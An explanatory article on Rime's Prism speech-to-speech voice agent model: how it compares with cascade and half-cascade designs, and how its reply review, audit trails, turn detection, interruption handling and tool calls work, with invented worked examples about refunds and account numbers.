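# Prism, Rime's fine-tunable speech-to-speech model

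## Rime, Prism and how voice agents work

Prism is a speech-to-speech model for automated telephone calls. Rime, a San Francisco company previously known for synthetic voices, launched it on 28 October 2026 for businesses that want software to take orders, book appointments or handle customers' questions by phone. A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and carries out tasks for the caller. The newer way to build one is with a speech-to-speech model, which takes in the caller's audio directly and answers in audio.

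In its launch release, Rime made these main claims:

- Prism is the first "frontier" speech-to-speech model (one in the class of the most capable models of the day) that customers can fine-tune.
- Rime trained the base model on millions of hours of human conversation.
- Training continues on each customer's own calls.
- Prism generates text before speech, so a company's own rules can review every word before the caller hears it.
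- It detects frustration and hesitation in callers and acts on them at once.
- A company can run it entirely within its own infrastructure.
- It outperforms leading speech-to-speech models by 50% in key tasks.

Several of these claims address complaints about how other voice agents work, and they are hard to judge without knowing how an agent turns a caller's speech into a reply.

### A caller's sentence in a cascade

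Suppose a clinic's voice agent offers a patient an appointment on Thursday. The patient answers, "I could do Thursday," pauses for a second and a half, and adds with a sigh, "I suppose."

The older design, called a cascade, chains together a speech-to-text model, a language model, and a text-to-speech model. The first transcribes the patient's audio while the patient is still talking. Rime's own speech-to-text service, for instance, sends partial transcripts during the sentence, then a final one for the agent to act on.

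A voice agent also needs turn detection, which LiveKit, a maker of tools for voice agents, describes as deciding when the user has finished so that the agent knows when to respond. The pause after "Thursday" makes this difficult. If the system treats the pause as the end of the turn, the agent starts talking over "I suppose". If the system waits longer after every silence to avoid this, every reply comes late.

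The finished transcript then goes to the language model, together with the clinic's written instructions and the conversation so far. To book the slot, the model issues a tool call, a structured request to outside software, in this case the clinic's calendar. The calendar returns its free times, and the language model writes a reply, which the text-to-speech model voices. A text-to-speech service can voice one sentence while the language model is still writing the next, and Rime's does so by default.

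Time to first audio is the delay between the end of the caller's turn and the first sound of the reply. Malloy (2026), in *How the Voice Agent API pipeline works*, divides the cascade that AssemblyAI sells into seven stages, from noise suppression to the telephone connection, and puts the total delay at roughly one second. Nicastro (2026), in *Rime Lands $24M Series A to Scale Voice AI*, reports under 700 milliseconds for a pipeline that uses Rime's voices on the hosting service Together AI. AssemblyAI's *Real-time speech-to-speech on one provider* gives about 90 milliseconds for speech generation, a small part of either total, so a faster voice alone would not shorten the wait much. According to Deepgram's *Architecture Overview*, each hand-off between separate services adds delay, new ways to fail, and more conversation state for developers to track. Deepgram sells a single connection to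 the whole chain as the remedy, but its criticism is consistent with how the parts fit together. Using a single connection saves developers work, though the parts still pass a transcript between them.

The transcript leaves out how the caller sounded. In the clinic's case, the language model receives something like "I could do Thursday, I suppose." A receptionist who heard the pause and the sigh would probably ask whether another day suited better, but the model has only the words, which accept the appointment. The transcript also loses laughter and the difference between a cheerful "that's fine" and a grudging one. Developers can keep some of this information by using the word-for-word mode of Rime's speech-to-text service, which keeps every spoken word, while the other mode produces tidier text. A false start or a repeated word may be a clue to doubt. Pitch, loudness and the length of a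 silence are still missing. The language model also can't go back to the sound to catch a mistake, so if the speech-to-text model gets the name of a drug wrong, the language model reasons about the wrong drug. Rime lets developers supply a list of names and phrases in advance to make such errors rarer.

### Speech to speech, with and without text

A speech-to-speech model receives the patient's sentence as sound. The system converts the audio into a stream of numbers and works out a reply from that stream, so the pause and the sigh are available to it. Whether they affect the reply depends on what the model has learned to do with them. In its launch release, Rime criticizes existing speech-to-speech models, which also receive the sound of the voice, for lacking emotional intelligence, and argues that customers cannot fine-tune them to detect frustration, hesitation or confusion.

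In its purest form, the design uses no text at any stage. Rangnath (2025), in *Deepgram Achieves Key Milestone*, announced such a model in February 2025. The design is attractive because it allows a conversation to flow more like one between people. Boysen (2026), in *Meet Rime*, an article for Rime's lead investor M13, attributes much of the robotic quality of today's agents to running the three steps in sequence, and says a single model can "think and respond at once".

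A company that replaces a cascade with a speech-to-speech model gives up the text. A cascade writes each reply before speaking it, so the clinic's software can check for a wrong dose or a promise the clinic cannot keep, and block it. The same text goes into the record of the call and is the natural place to correct how the agent pronounces a medicine. If the model produces only sound, the clinic can transcribe the call afterwards, or monitor the audio as it plays and cut the agent off, but either way the patient has already heard at least the start of the mistake. That may be tolerable for a restaurant, but the hospitals and lenders Rime has been trying to win as customers have more reason to object.

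A half-cascade is a compromise between the two. It takes in audio directly, like a speech-to-speech model, but writes its reply as text before a speech generator voices it. PolyAI, another maker of voice agents, uses this design, keeping its speech generator separate from its conversation model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), PolyAI does this so that it can change a voice, an accent or an intonation without retraining the conversation model, and so that customers can run the speech generator on their own hardware and control what they spend on it. PolyAI contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT Realtime and Google's Gemini Live, where the voice is part of the model and, by PolyAI's account, harder to control and more expensive to run. PolyAI also has a product to sell, but the advantage in swapping voices follows from the design.

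A half-cascade can still lose tone when it replies. The model may have detected the patient's sigh, but if it passes only the words "Would Friday be easier?" to the speech generator, the generator has to infer from those words how gently to say them. Unless its parts exchange more than plain text, a half-cascade therefore captures what a transcript loses about the caller more reliably than it conveys feeling in the reply.

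Rime says Prism generates text before speech, which puts the model in this middle group. Three months before the launch, Boysen's article described Rime as combining transcription, reasoning and synthesis in a single speech-to-speech model. The two descriptions are compatible, since a tightly integrated system can generate text internally while still taking in and producing sound, but they suggest rather different systems to a buyer. The label "speech-to-speech" does not help much, because AssemblyAI uses it for a product that would ordinarily be called a cascade, in which one model transcribes the caller, a second writes the reply and a third speaks it. It is more useful to ask where a system turns sound into text and who can act on that text.

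Full duplex is a separate property, the ability to listen and speak at the same time, as people do on a telephone. A system without it has to divide the call into turns, even if it takes those turns quickly and stops when the caller interrupts. A full-duplex agent can also produce backchannels, short acknowledgments such as "uh-huh" that don't try to take over the turn. OpenAI's GPT-Live voice models are full duplex. They can say "mhmm" while the user talks or stay quiet while the user thinks, and they pass harder questions to a larger model in the background. OpenAI gave outside developers access on 10 September 2026, as announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), and pitched the model for business use as well as consumer apps. Prism came out seven weeks later. Rime lists turn detection and interruption handling as built into Prism, but a system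 can have both without being full duplex.

Fine-tuning, the other term in Rime's headline claim, is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific set of data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and instead gives the model written instructions about what to say and what to avoid. Almost any voice agent accepts a prompt, and in Prism a developer can even replace the instructions in the middle of a call. Lily Clifford, Rime's chief executive, drew the contrast in the launch release: "A generic model with a custom prompt is not your voice." If the clinic's agent keeps mistaking reluctance for consent, an instruction to watch for hesitation may or may not help, but training on calls where patients hesitated could change how the model responds to the sound itself.

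### Rime before Prism

Clifford founded Rime in 2022 with Brooke Larson and Ares Geovanos (Geovanis in some of the company's own material). Clifford was then a doctoral student at Stanford, researching how to select training data for speech models. Larson, also a linguist, had taught at Harvard and worked on Amazon's Alexa, and Geovanos was an engineer from Stanford. Boysen traces the company to Clifford's finding that a model trained only on clean audiobook narration scored well on narration but did very badly on real conversation. Unlike narration, conversation was hard to collect and even harder to annotate, so the founders built a studio in a San Francisco basement and began recording it themselves.

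Rime's first products were text-to-speech models, which other companies used as the last step in their cascades. Unusual Ventures, which led the seed round, dates it to April 2023 in *Announcing Our Investment in Rime's $24M Series A* (2026). The press first reported the amount, $5.5 million, two years later, in Axios' *AI voice startup Rime raises $5.5M seed* (2025), and some later accounts date the round itself to May 2025. Axios also reported that more than 20 large customers, including Domino's and Wingstop, were by then using Rime's technology in over 100 million phone conversations a month.

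The volume does not seem to have grown much since. In July 2026 Rime put it at "nearly 100 million phone calls monthly", and in the same release at over 100 million monthly "interactions". These are round numbers and may not measure the same thing. The named customers did change, from restaurant chains to the Mayo Clinic, the lender Upstart, the insurer Asurion and the business-telephone company Dialpad. Rime mainly supplied the voice in all these calls and interactions, so the figures are evidence that it can serve speech at scale, but little evidence of how well Prism conducts a conversation.

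Rime released three families of text-to-speech models before Prism: Mist, Arcana and Coda. Mist is the fast one. Its third version came out in April 2026, and according to Nicastro, it starts returning data within about 40 milliseconds in nine requests out of ten. It also lets customers fix the pronunciation of brand names and medical terms. Arcana was built for expressiveness. Coda came out six weeks after Mist v3 and became the flagship. Rime describes it as a language-model backbone joined to a dedicated speech engine and trained on full-duplex conversations, in which people can talk over one another. On 15 August 2026, Rime's cloud service began sending Arcana requests to Coda, and Arcana stopped receiving updates for customers who ran it themselves.

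Nicastro reports that the research company Miravoice compared 12 voices from Rime, ElevenLabs and Google over nearly 100,000 automated calls and found that Rime's kept the most callers on the line. Rime says the difference in hang-ups during the introduction was statistically significant. The result supports the founders' view that a voice suited to conversation affects what callers do. However, the test compared voices and did not vary how well the agent understood callers.

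By the summer of 2026 Rime had decided to build a model that could handle the whole conversation. On 15 July it announced a $24 million Series A, its first large venture round after the seed, and in the headline promised "the World's First Enterprise-Ready Speech-to-Speech Model". M13 led the round, joined by Twilio Ventures, Corazon Capital and Unusual Ventures. Rime planned to use the money to hire staff and expand its conversational dataset roughly tenfold. It also announced a chief scientist, Rafael Valle, who had led audio research at Meta's Superintelligence Lab and earlier worked on audio at Nvidia.

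Prism came out exactly fifteen weeks later. That is a short time to collect a dataset, train a model on it and test it with customers, so much of the work had probably begun before the announcement. Dialpad's involvement also suggests an early start. Shezan Kazi, its vice president for AI products, said in the launch release that Dialpad had been a design partner on Prism "from the start".

### What customers could use, and when

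The launch release on 28 October invited readers to try Prism that day. On 24 October, the index of Rime's technical documentation had no page on Prism. It covered only text to speech, including how to generate it, run it, and connect it to other companies' voice-agent software. By 2 November, Rime's changelog, which lists changes to its products, described Prism as "now available", so developers had a documented way to use the model within five days of the launch, whatever form the launch-day trial took.

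Rime offered Prism as a cloud service. A developer's program opened a continuous connection to Rime's servers, sent the caller's audio, and received the agent's audio along with the text of the reply, for captions and logs. The service included tool calls, with spoken fillers to cover the silence while a tool ran. Rime supplied software kits for four programming languages and borrowed the event names of OpenAI's Realtime interface, so a program written for OpenAI's voice models needed only a few changes to use Prism. This was a practical choice for a newcomer, because it made side-by-side trials easy for OpenAI's customers, whom Rime hoped to win.

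The first version of Prism was also limited to English and four voices. In late November, Coda offered 313 voices in ten languages through Rime's cloud service. (Nicastro had said Coda had more than 600 voices in over 50 languages, far more than Rime's documentation listed.) A bank with many Spanish-speaking callers could buy a Spanish voice from Rime for its existing cascade, but it could not use Prism for those calls.

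Prism had not become Rime's default product either. On 25 November, four weeks after the launch, Rime's documentation invited developers to talk to a Prism agent through their own microphones, but still called Coda the flagship and recommended Coda for new projects. Dialpad had taken on Rime as text-to-speech provider for its voice agents on 10 September, according to Rime's announcement at the time. Seven weeks later, when the Prism launch release appeared, Kazi was still "looking forward to rolling it out", so even the design partner had not yet put Prism into general use.

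## Writing the reply as text before speaking it

A company's phone software streams the caller's audio to Prism, which writes a reply as text. The company's software can check that text before Prism turns it into speech. When Prism launched, Rime advertised this text stage as "Architectural Guardrails" and said it also provided "Flawless Auditability". How well these promises hold up depends on when the company receives the text and what can still go wrong afterwards.

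### From the caller's audio to the reply

Rime documents the input and output of this process better than the steps between them. According to Rime's changelog, developers can get a running transcript of the caller's words for live captions, as well as the audio and text of the reply.

The output side looks like a half-cascade, with a separate speech generator. In late November, Rime moved Prism to a new model and, in the same update, gave it nearly all the voices of Coda, the company's text-to-speech model. Prism went from four voices to about 300 in under a month, which is much easier with a separate speech component, since adding hundreds of voices to the conversation model itself would normally take more training. The checking step is stronger evidence because it lets a company replace Prism's sentence with its own and have Prism speak it, so some part of the system must be able to voice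 text that the conversation model did not write.

This still leaves open how the parts fit together. Prism might pass plain text to the same Coda engine that Rime sells separately. It might also pass instructions about delivery, or give the speech generator some of the internal numbers behind its choice of words. In Rime's text-to-speech service each Coda voice speaks a single language, but in Prism they all speak English, including the Japanese and Arabic ones. This is only weak evidence against the plain-text arrangement, because a speech engine can often read English in a voice recorded in another language.

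How Prism handles input is less certain. It may take in sound directly, as a half-cascade does, and produce the live transcript as a by-product, or it may work from the transcript. In OpenAI's Realtime interface, whose event names Prism borrows, a separate recognizer produces the transcript. OpenAI warns developers that this transcript may differ from the model's own interpretation and calls it "a rough guide". Prism's transcript arrives under the same event name, but that doesn't establish how it is produced. LiveKit lists Prism among its realtime models, which *Realtime model integrations* describes as consuming and producing speech directly. But LiveKit sorts models by how developers connect to them, so a cascade offered through the same kind of connection could be listed there too.

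PolyAI suspects that OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1 is such a cascade, because it did no better than ordinary cascades on test questions that depended on the sound of the call. PolyAI competes with OpenAI and wrote the test. The model may instead receive the sound but make little use of it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports this pattern in models that take in speech. The paper compares such models with cascades built on the same language model, and one speech model, Ultravox, was almost indistinguishable from its matching cascade. The models' internal states still contained information about tone, but their decisions rested on text-like representations. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, behaved differently, which the paper attributes to training objectives more than architecture.

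A buyer would learn more from testing Prism than from a diagram of its parts. They could say "Thursday's fine" cheerfully, then with obvious reluctance, and see whether the reply changes.

### How reply review works

Rime's first changelog entry on Prism listed the reply text as available for captions and logs, but no way to hold back the speech until the text had been checked. Rime added that feature in the version of 11 November, two weeks after advertising it in the launch release, though it may have given partners such as Dialpad an earlier version. Until then, other customers could write instructions for the model, which influence what it says but don't guarantee it. A developer could also have built a crude check, since their program received both the text and the audio and could have held the audio until it had checked the text. But if the program had blocked a sentence, Prism would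 have received no signal that the caller never heard it.

With reply review, Prism sends each part of a reply to the customer's backend, the software on the customer's own servers, before speaking it. The backend can approve the part, replace it or stop the reply. The customer has to supply that software and its rules. Reply review is optional, and the changelog lists it only for Prism's WebSocket interface, which keeps a continuous connection between a developer's program and Rime's servers. Customers who use Rime's software kits or its LiveKit plugin may need to confirm that they can get it too.

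Checking text before speaking it is an old idea in cascades. LiveKit's *Simple Content Filter* compares each chunk of the language model's output with a list of banned words and substitutes "CONTENT FILTERED" before the text reaches the voice. PolyAI's *Response control* describes a similar filter for blocking phrases. Developers can do part of this with OpenAI's voice models. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* covers generating text as well as audio, and a separate text-to-speech model could speak the text after a check. Rime's contribution is to let customers check the text within a speech-to-speech service, instead of assembling a system to do it. Some rivals offer nothing comparable. The connection to Hydra, Smallest AI's speech-to-speech model, carries only audio, so a company that wants to read Hydra's replies has to transcribe them itself.

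### Example: a refund above the limit

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $100 without a manager's approval. A caller's $180 lamp arrived broken, and Prism writes, "I'm so sorry the lamp arrived broken. I'll refund the full $180 today." Assume each sentence counts as one part.

The backend lets the apology through because it contains no commitment. The next sentence contains a promise of $180, which is over the limit, so the backend sends back a replacement: "I can refund $100 now and ask a manager about the rest." The caller hears the apology followed by an offer the shop can honour.

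The figures below are invented to show how the time taken by the check causes a delay. They are based on the assumptions that each check takes 0.3 seconds, speech starts 0.1 seconds after approval, the apology lasts two seconds, and Prism keeps writing while the backend decides.

| Seconds after Prism starts writing | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Prism finishes writing the apology | 0.4 | 0.4 |
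| Caller starts to hear the apology | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Prism finishes writing the refund sentence | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Backend returns the replacement | – | 1.0 |
| Apology ends and the next sentence begins | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The caller waits 0.3 seconds longer for the first word but has no further delay, because the second check finishes while the apology is still playing. There is a silence before a later part only if Prism hasn't written, cleared and started voicing it by the time the previous part ends. If the backend had to look up the customer's history and took 2.5 seconds on the refund sentence, the replacement would be ready at 3.3 seconds, half a second after the apology ended.

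It therefore makes sense to keep the check on the opening words quick and save slower checks for later in the reply. Tyk, which sells software for managing companies' use of AI models, offers templates for a pattern-matching filter and a check by a language model. The pattern-matching template covers refund promises, among other things. A pattern can spot "$180" almost instantly, but a simple one would miss "I'll cover all of it". A language model would probably catch both but would take longer.

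The size of each part also matters. If Prism split its replies into short phrases, the backend might approve "I'll refund the full" before receiving the amount. Tyk's pattern filter deals with this by waiting for 150 characters of streamed text before checking it. Prism's whole reply about the lamp is only 70 characters, so on a phone call a filter like Tyk's would often hold back the entire reply. That is safer, but it loses the overlap between checking and speaking that kept the delay down in the example.

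Stopping the reply would have been clumsier than replacing it, because the caller would have heard an apology and then nothing. Akka's *Streaming and flow control*, a guide from a maker of software for running AI agents, describes the same problem with streamed text, where the recipient already has the parts that passed by the time a block takes effect. Akka also recommends that a required check "fails closed", so that an error or a timeout blocks the content. On the phone, applying that rule strictly means the caller hears silence when a server is slow, so the shop would do well to have a harmless stock sentence ready.

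The replacement sentence must also go into the conversation history. If the history keeps the original, Prism might later tell the caller that $180 is on its way. A company can test this by replacing an offer during a trial call and then asking the agent to repeat what it offered.

### Does the company review every word?

Reply review lets a company read Prism's replies before the caller hears them, which is most of what Rime advertised. But Rime's claim covers "every word", and Prism also speaks short fillers while a tool is running. A filler such as "Let me get that refund sorted for you" would sound like a promise to most callers, so a company should make sure that fillers go through the same check before relying on the claim.

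A reply can also pass the check and be wrong. Suppose a caller complains about an extra fifteen dollars on a bill and Prism mistakes it for fifty. The reply "I'll refund the fifty dollars" would pass because the refund is well under the shop's limit. A backend that looked up the order could catch the error, but one that checked only the reply would miss it.

Other mistakes happen after the text has passed. An apology can come out sounding bored. A speech generator also has to decide how to read abbreviated text such as "5/6", which might be a date or a fraction. Rime's text-to-speech service converts numbers, dates and currency into spoken form before generating sound, and Prism presumably needs a similar step. That step can go badly wrong. Rime says an 11 November update to the self-hosted version of Coda raised the share of Japanese test lines read correctly from 32% to 80% and introduced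 a few new errors. Prism speaks only English, so it may make far fewer such errors, but a check on the text would not catch them.

Writing the reply as text first should make pronunciation easier to control, since a company can correct a word before the voice speaks it. Rime says Prism customers can control pronunciation. However, an index of Rime's documentation from before it covered Prism lists custom pronunciations only for the English version of Mist v3. Together AI (2025) had already presented Mist, rather than the more expressive Arcana, as the model for pronunciation control. Prism's voices now come from Coda, Arcana's successor.

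Since 11 November, the self-hosted versions of Coda and Mist v3 have accepted every English phoneme, or unit of sound, so developers can spell words by sound. The Prism entries in Rime's changelog don't include such a setting. A company could probably work around this by using reply review to replace a drug's name with a spelling that Prism reads correctly, but the odd spelling might appear in the call's records. PolyAI handles pronunciation more directly, with a list of rules that its software applies before generating speech.

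The most expensive mistakes may be actions rather than words. If Prism orders a $180 refund through a tool call and then writes "I've refunded $180", the backend can change the sentence but not the refund. Changing the sentence would make matters worse, because the agent would be offering $100 after the shop had paid $180. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, makes a related point about Moshi, a speech model that produces a stream of text alongside its audio. The text lets developers see some more of what the model is doing, but it doesn't show every step that leads to an action. The shop should therefore enforce its $100 limit in the refund software and use reply review to control what the agent promises.

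### Audit trails

Rime also says that writing text first gives businesses "quick and complete audit trails". The text does make auditing easier, since a supervisor can search thousands of replies for the word "refund" in less time than it takes to listen to one call. The text of the agent's replies is also free of speech recognition errors, because it is the model's own output.

The caller's speech still has to be transcribed, and the two common methods have opposite weaknesses. PolyAI's conversation model, Dialog-RSN-1, transcribes the caller after it has replied, so the transcript reflects the interpretation behind the reply. If the model interpreted "fifteen dollars" as "fifty dollars", the transcript would probably contain the same mistake and match the agent's reply. OpenAI's separate recognizer might correctly output "fifteen", which would expose the mistake but not show how the model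 interpreted the word. Recognizers also make errors. In PolyAI's tests, OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe had a word error rate of 7.8%, or 6.9% when PolyAI gave it the context of the conversation. Because either kind of transcript can be wrong, the company would need the recording to settle a dispute over what the caller said.

The written and spoken replies can also differ. Suppose Prism writes "I can refund $100 now, but only if you return the lamp", and the speech stops after "now". The full text would show a condition that the caller never heard. Since the version of 11 November, when a reply's audio reaches Prism's length limit, Rime reports the cut and keeps only the spoken words in both the reply text and the history. The same mismatch occurs when the caller interrupts. For its text-to-speech service, Rime supplies the start and end time of each word in English and Spanish, so a developer's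 software can work out the last word it played, though the caller may not have heard that word on a bad mobile connection.

*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of testing methods, warns that a transcript is an imperfect record of what was "heard, rendered, or executed". For the lamp call, a useful audit trail would need the recording of both speakers, Prism's original sentence, the backend's decision and replacement, and the refund system's own entry. The time stamps that Rime added to Prism's messages in November make these records easier to line up. The shop would have to store them itself, because Rime's setting for keeping request data is off by default and is meant to help Rime investigate support issues and improve speech quality. Prism gives a company good material for an audit, but whether the record is "complete" depends on what the company saves, and "flawless"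 is an exaggeration.

### What text-first speech gains and loses

PolyAI faced the same choice and settled on a half-cascade. It argues that most of the benefit of working with audio comes from listening, such as noticing the hesitation before a "yes". It sees only a few cases in which the speech generator needs the caller's audio, especially now that developers can give text-to-speech models written directions and emotion tags. It also argues that a general-purpose model needs a lot of computing power to generate natural speech quickly enough.

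PolyAI reports that after a national restaurant group switched to Dialog-RSN-1, the share of calls resolved without a human rose by 11% in relative terms. This is a vendor's account of a single customer. Because an ordinary cascade also writes the reply as text, the result is better evidence for listening to the audio than for writing the reply as text.

Research on these designs gives other reasons to keep the text. *FireRedChat* (Chen, Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice system that the Chinese company Xiaohongshu built in cascaded and half-cascaded versions. The paper names two common problems with models that go straight from speech to speech. Training on audio can make a language model lose abilities it learned from text, and the same words take up a different number of units in speech than in writing, which complicates training. Moshi's developers added its text stream to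 improve the quality of its replies. These findings make it plausible that text-first generation improves word accuracy, as Rime claims when it says the method brings "increased word and intention accuracy". They don't support the claim about intention, because Prism has to work out what the caller intends before it writes anything.

A text stage need not be slow either. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* cites a tutorial by Qiu and colleagues in which their streaming cascade began to answer in 755 milliseconds, while the end-to-end systems they hosted themselves missed their real-time target. The survey notes that the result applies to those particular set-ups and does not rule out faster end-to-end systems.

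The argument against writing the reply as text first is easiest to appreciate by listening to a model that works without text. Block's *Dessa* presents a research preview that the payments company trained from scratch on recorded human conversation. In Block's demo recordings, Dessa laughs mid-sentence, gasps "oh my god" under its breath and speaks louder when asked. Block chose these recordings, and they show people chatting rather than doing tasks such as changing a delivery address. Still, a script would struggle to capture a well-timed laugh. The drawback is that a business would have no script to check before Dessa spoke.

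Speech made from text can also be expressive. In a technical paper that VentureBeat quotes, Rime wrote that its earlier model Arcana "laughs, sighs, hums, audibly breathes" and infers emotion from context. But the same words can call for different deliveries. "That's fine, we can cancel it" should be said differently to a caller who has changed holiday plans than to someone cancelling a dead parent's phone contract. Earlier sentences may be enough for the speech generator to infer which delivery fits, but the only clue may have been in the caller's voice.

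Chen and colleagues try to solve this with a half-cascade that writes its reply as text, then has a text-to-speech model use the caller's audio to guide the delivery. In principle, a company could check the words and still get a voice that responds to the caller's mood. But the three measures they propose for judging voice systems cover interruptions, the detection of finished turns, and delay, so they wouldn't show whether the replies sound more appropriate.

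If Prism works in a similar way, Rime's customers lose little by having the reply in writing first. But if the Coda voices receive only words, the generator has to infer the right delivery from them. Reply review makes this harder, since the backend may have written the replacement sentence without access to the caller's voice. The angry owner of the broken lamp could get a warm apology followed by a chirpy offer of $100. For refunds, prescriptions and loan terms, that is probably a risk worth taking, because a wrong promise does more damage than an awkward tone. It is harder to justify on a bereavement line, where callers may care more about how the agent sounds than about its exact words.

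## Taking turns, handling interruptions and using tools during a call

Callers also judge an agent by its timing, which is hard to get right, as the clinic's patient who paused after "Thursday" showed. People in conversation switch turns in a fraction of a second. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that OpenAI's earlier voice systems couldn't keep up because the language model couldn't start work until a much smaller model had guessed whether the user had finished speaking.

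### Deciding when the caller has finished

The simplest turn detector is a timer. LiveKit's *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection* describes a version in which a neural network labels each piece of audio as speech or not speech. The timer starts when speech stops, and the turn ends if the timer reaches the developer's limit before speech resumes. The same limit applies to a caller who just says "yes" and a caller who pauses to read a bank card, so it is usually too long for the first or too short for the second.

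Newer detectors also use the caller's words and tone. A caller who says "My account number is" hasn't finished, however long the silence that follows, and a speaker's pitch often stays level when they have more to say. LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* introduces two models that get both kinds of clue from the audio, without waiting for a transcript. AssemblyAI's speech recognizer keeps the turn open if the caller pauses partway through a number, such as a phone number.

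Prism has its own turn detector, which developers adjust mainly through two settings. Eagerness controls how readily Prism treats a pause as the end of a turn. The minimum silence, which Rime added on 11 November, is how long the caller must be quiet before a turn can end. If it is set to zero, a pause of any length can end the turn, and the rest of the detector determines whether it does.

Until late November, the default eagerness, "auto", kept the minimum at zero throughout the call. Now, if Prism repeatedly interrupts a caller, the minimum rises to as much as 900 milliseconds, then falls once the interruptions stop. It stays at zero for other callers. Rime says Prism now interrupts such callers less often, but gives no figure. It also says replies to them can come up to 900 milliseconds later. Developers who preferred the old behaviour can choose "medium" eagerness or set the minimum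 themselves.

*Configuring turn detection and interruptions in LiveKit Agents* (Campbell, 2026) describes a similar "dynamic" mode, which adjusts the wait between two limits (0.3 and 2.5 seconds in the example) according to the caller's pattern of pauses. LiveKit can therefore lengthen the wait for a slow speaker before the agent has interrupted anyone, while Prism does so only after an interruption. But Prism adds no delay for slow speakers whose pauses it already classifies correctly.

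### Example: an account number with pauses

Suppose an electricity company's agent asks for a twelve-digit account number, and the caller reads it off a bill in three groups of four. Each group takes 1.2 seconds to say, and the caller pauses for 600 milliseconds between groups, finishing after 4.8 seconds. Assume that Prism needs half a second from the end of a turn to the first sound of its reply. (These timings are invented.)

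With a minimum silence of zero, Prism ends the turn after four digits if the detector doesn't recognize that the number is incomplete. Prism then starts talking half a second later, just before the caller goes on to the fifth digit. Suppose it takes two seconds to sort out who should speak, and the caller then rereads the whole number without another interruption.

With a minimum silence of 700 milliseconds, the pauses are too short to end the turn, so the caller can finish the number without being interrupted. But the same minimum applies after the last digit, so the reply comes 700 milliseconds later than it could have.

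| Minimum silence | What happens | Reply starts after | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Prism recognizes that the number is incomplete | 5.3 s | None |
| 0 ms | Prism cuts in after four digits | 9.1 s | 3.8 s |
| 700 ms | The caller finishes undisturbed | 6.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 900 ms | The caller finishes undisturbed | 6.2 s | 0.9 s |

A fixed minimum wait applies to every answer in the call, including each "yes" and "no", so 700 milliseconds adds up to 14 seconds of silence over twenty turns. On these figures, the wait saves time only if it prevents at least one interruption every five turns or so. A company might choose it anyway, because most people mind an interruption more than a short wait, and reading the number twice gives the agent another opportunity to get a digit wrong.

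The "auto" setting avoids most of this delay by making only some callers wait. But if the account number is the first thing the agent asks for, the minimum will be zero when the caller starts reading. It has to rise above 600 milliseconds to help, and Rime doesn't say in its changelog how many cut-ins that takes. If the caller stops for two seconds to turn the bill over, even the full 900 milliseconds is too short.

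A developer can handle a number of known length better, because the company's backend has been able to end a turn itself since 11 November. For a twelve-digit number, the backend could set the minimum to 900 milliseconds, count the digits as they arrive in the live transcript, and end the turn at the twelfth. The caller could then pause for most of a second between groups of digits and still get a prompt answer, provided the transcript keeps up. The long minimum would slow down the other answers unless the developer lowered it again afterwards. Prism reports the minimum that applied to each turn, so a log of a trial call would show whether a change had taken effect.

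### "Uh-huh" or "stop"?

When a caller speaks while the agent is talking, the agent has to tell whether the caller wants it to stop or continue. Since 11 November, Prism callers have been able to say "uh-huh" or "okay" without interrupting the reply. Developers who connect through the WebSocket interface can also adjust what counts as an interruption by setting a minimum number of words, a list of interrupting phrases and a list of acknowledgments.

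Suppose the electricity company sets the minimum to three words, lists "stop" and "wait" as interruptions, and lists "uh-huh", "okay" and "right" as acknowledgments. Prism is reading out the terms of a payment plan. If the settings work as their names suggest, "uh-huh" has no effect, "wait" stops the reply, and "that's not mine" stops it at the third word. But if the caller says "wrong", Prism carries on, because the word is on neither list and is below the three-word minimum. The company can add "wrong" to the interruption list, though it will probably learn of many such words only from complaints.

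"Okay" is harder, since it can mean "go on" or, said sharply, "I've heard enough". A list of phrases treats both the same way. LiveKit instead trained a model to distinguish interruptions from acknowledgments by their sound, including how sharply the speech starts, how long it lasts, and its pitch and rhythm. The model uses the first few hundred milliseconds of speech, whereas three words take about a second to say, and Prism and the caller talk over each other during that time. But Prism's lists are predictable. A lender that wants "stop" to always stop the agent can add it to the list and test it, and will find that rule easier to explain to a regulator than a neural network's output.

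### Push-to-talk

A company can also switch off Prism's turn detection, so that only the company's backend ends turns. This suits push-to-talk, where the user holds down a button while speaking, for example in a noisy warehouse. Telephone callers could use their keypad instead. The agent could ask them to read out their account number and then press the pound key, and the backend would end the turn when it detected the tone. Callers could pause for as long as they liked while reading the number, and the reply could start as soon as they pressed the key.

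Manual control requires more programming by the company, and Campbell recommends it only to developers who need to decide exactly when turns start and end. If a user releases the button, then presses it again to add something before the agent has answered, Prism rejects the earlier request for a reply so that the user doesn't get an answer to half a question. The developer's program has to recognize that rejection and request a reply again at the end of the new turn.

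### From a request to a result

Once the agent has the account number, it still needs a tool to answer a question such as "How much do I owe?" The developer gives Prism a list of tools in advance, each with a name, a description and the information it requires. Prism responds to the question with a tool call that names the balance lookup and includes the account number. The developer's program then queries the billing system and sends back the result, say $84.20 due on 12 December, for Prism to put into words.

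LiveKit gives the example of a refund tool that takes about six seconds to verify an order and eight more to issue the refund. Unless the developer plans for this wait, the agent is silent for all fourteen seconds and can't respond to anything else the caller says. The language model also has no record that the tool is running, so it tends to call the tool again, which could mean paying the refund twice.

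Prism's spoken fillers, such as "Let me pull that up," are enough for a two-second lookup but not a fourteen-second one. A company with slow systems would need several spoken updates or faster systems. Google's Gemini Live continues the conversation by default while a tool runs. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* advises developers to turn this off for payments and bookings, so that the model can't confirm an outcome before the tool returns a result. If the caller speaks during one of these waits, Google's server cancels the tool call. The payment may already have gone through by then, so the company's software must handle a repeated request without making the payment twice.

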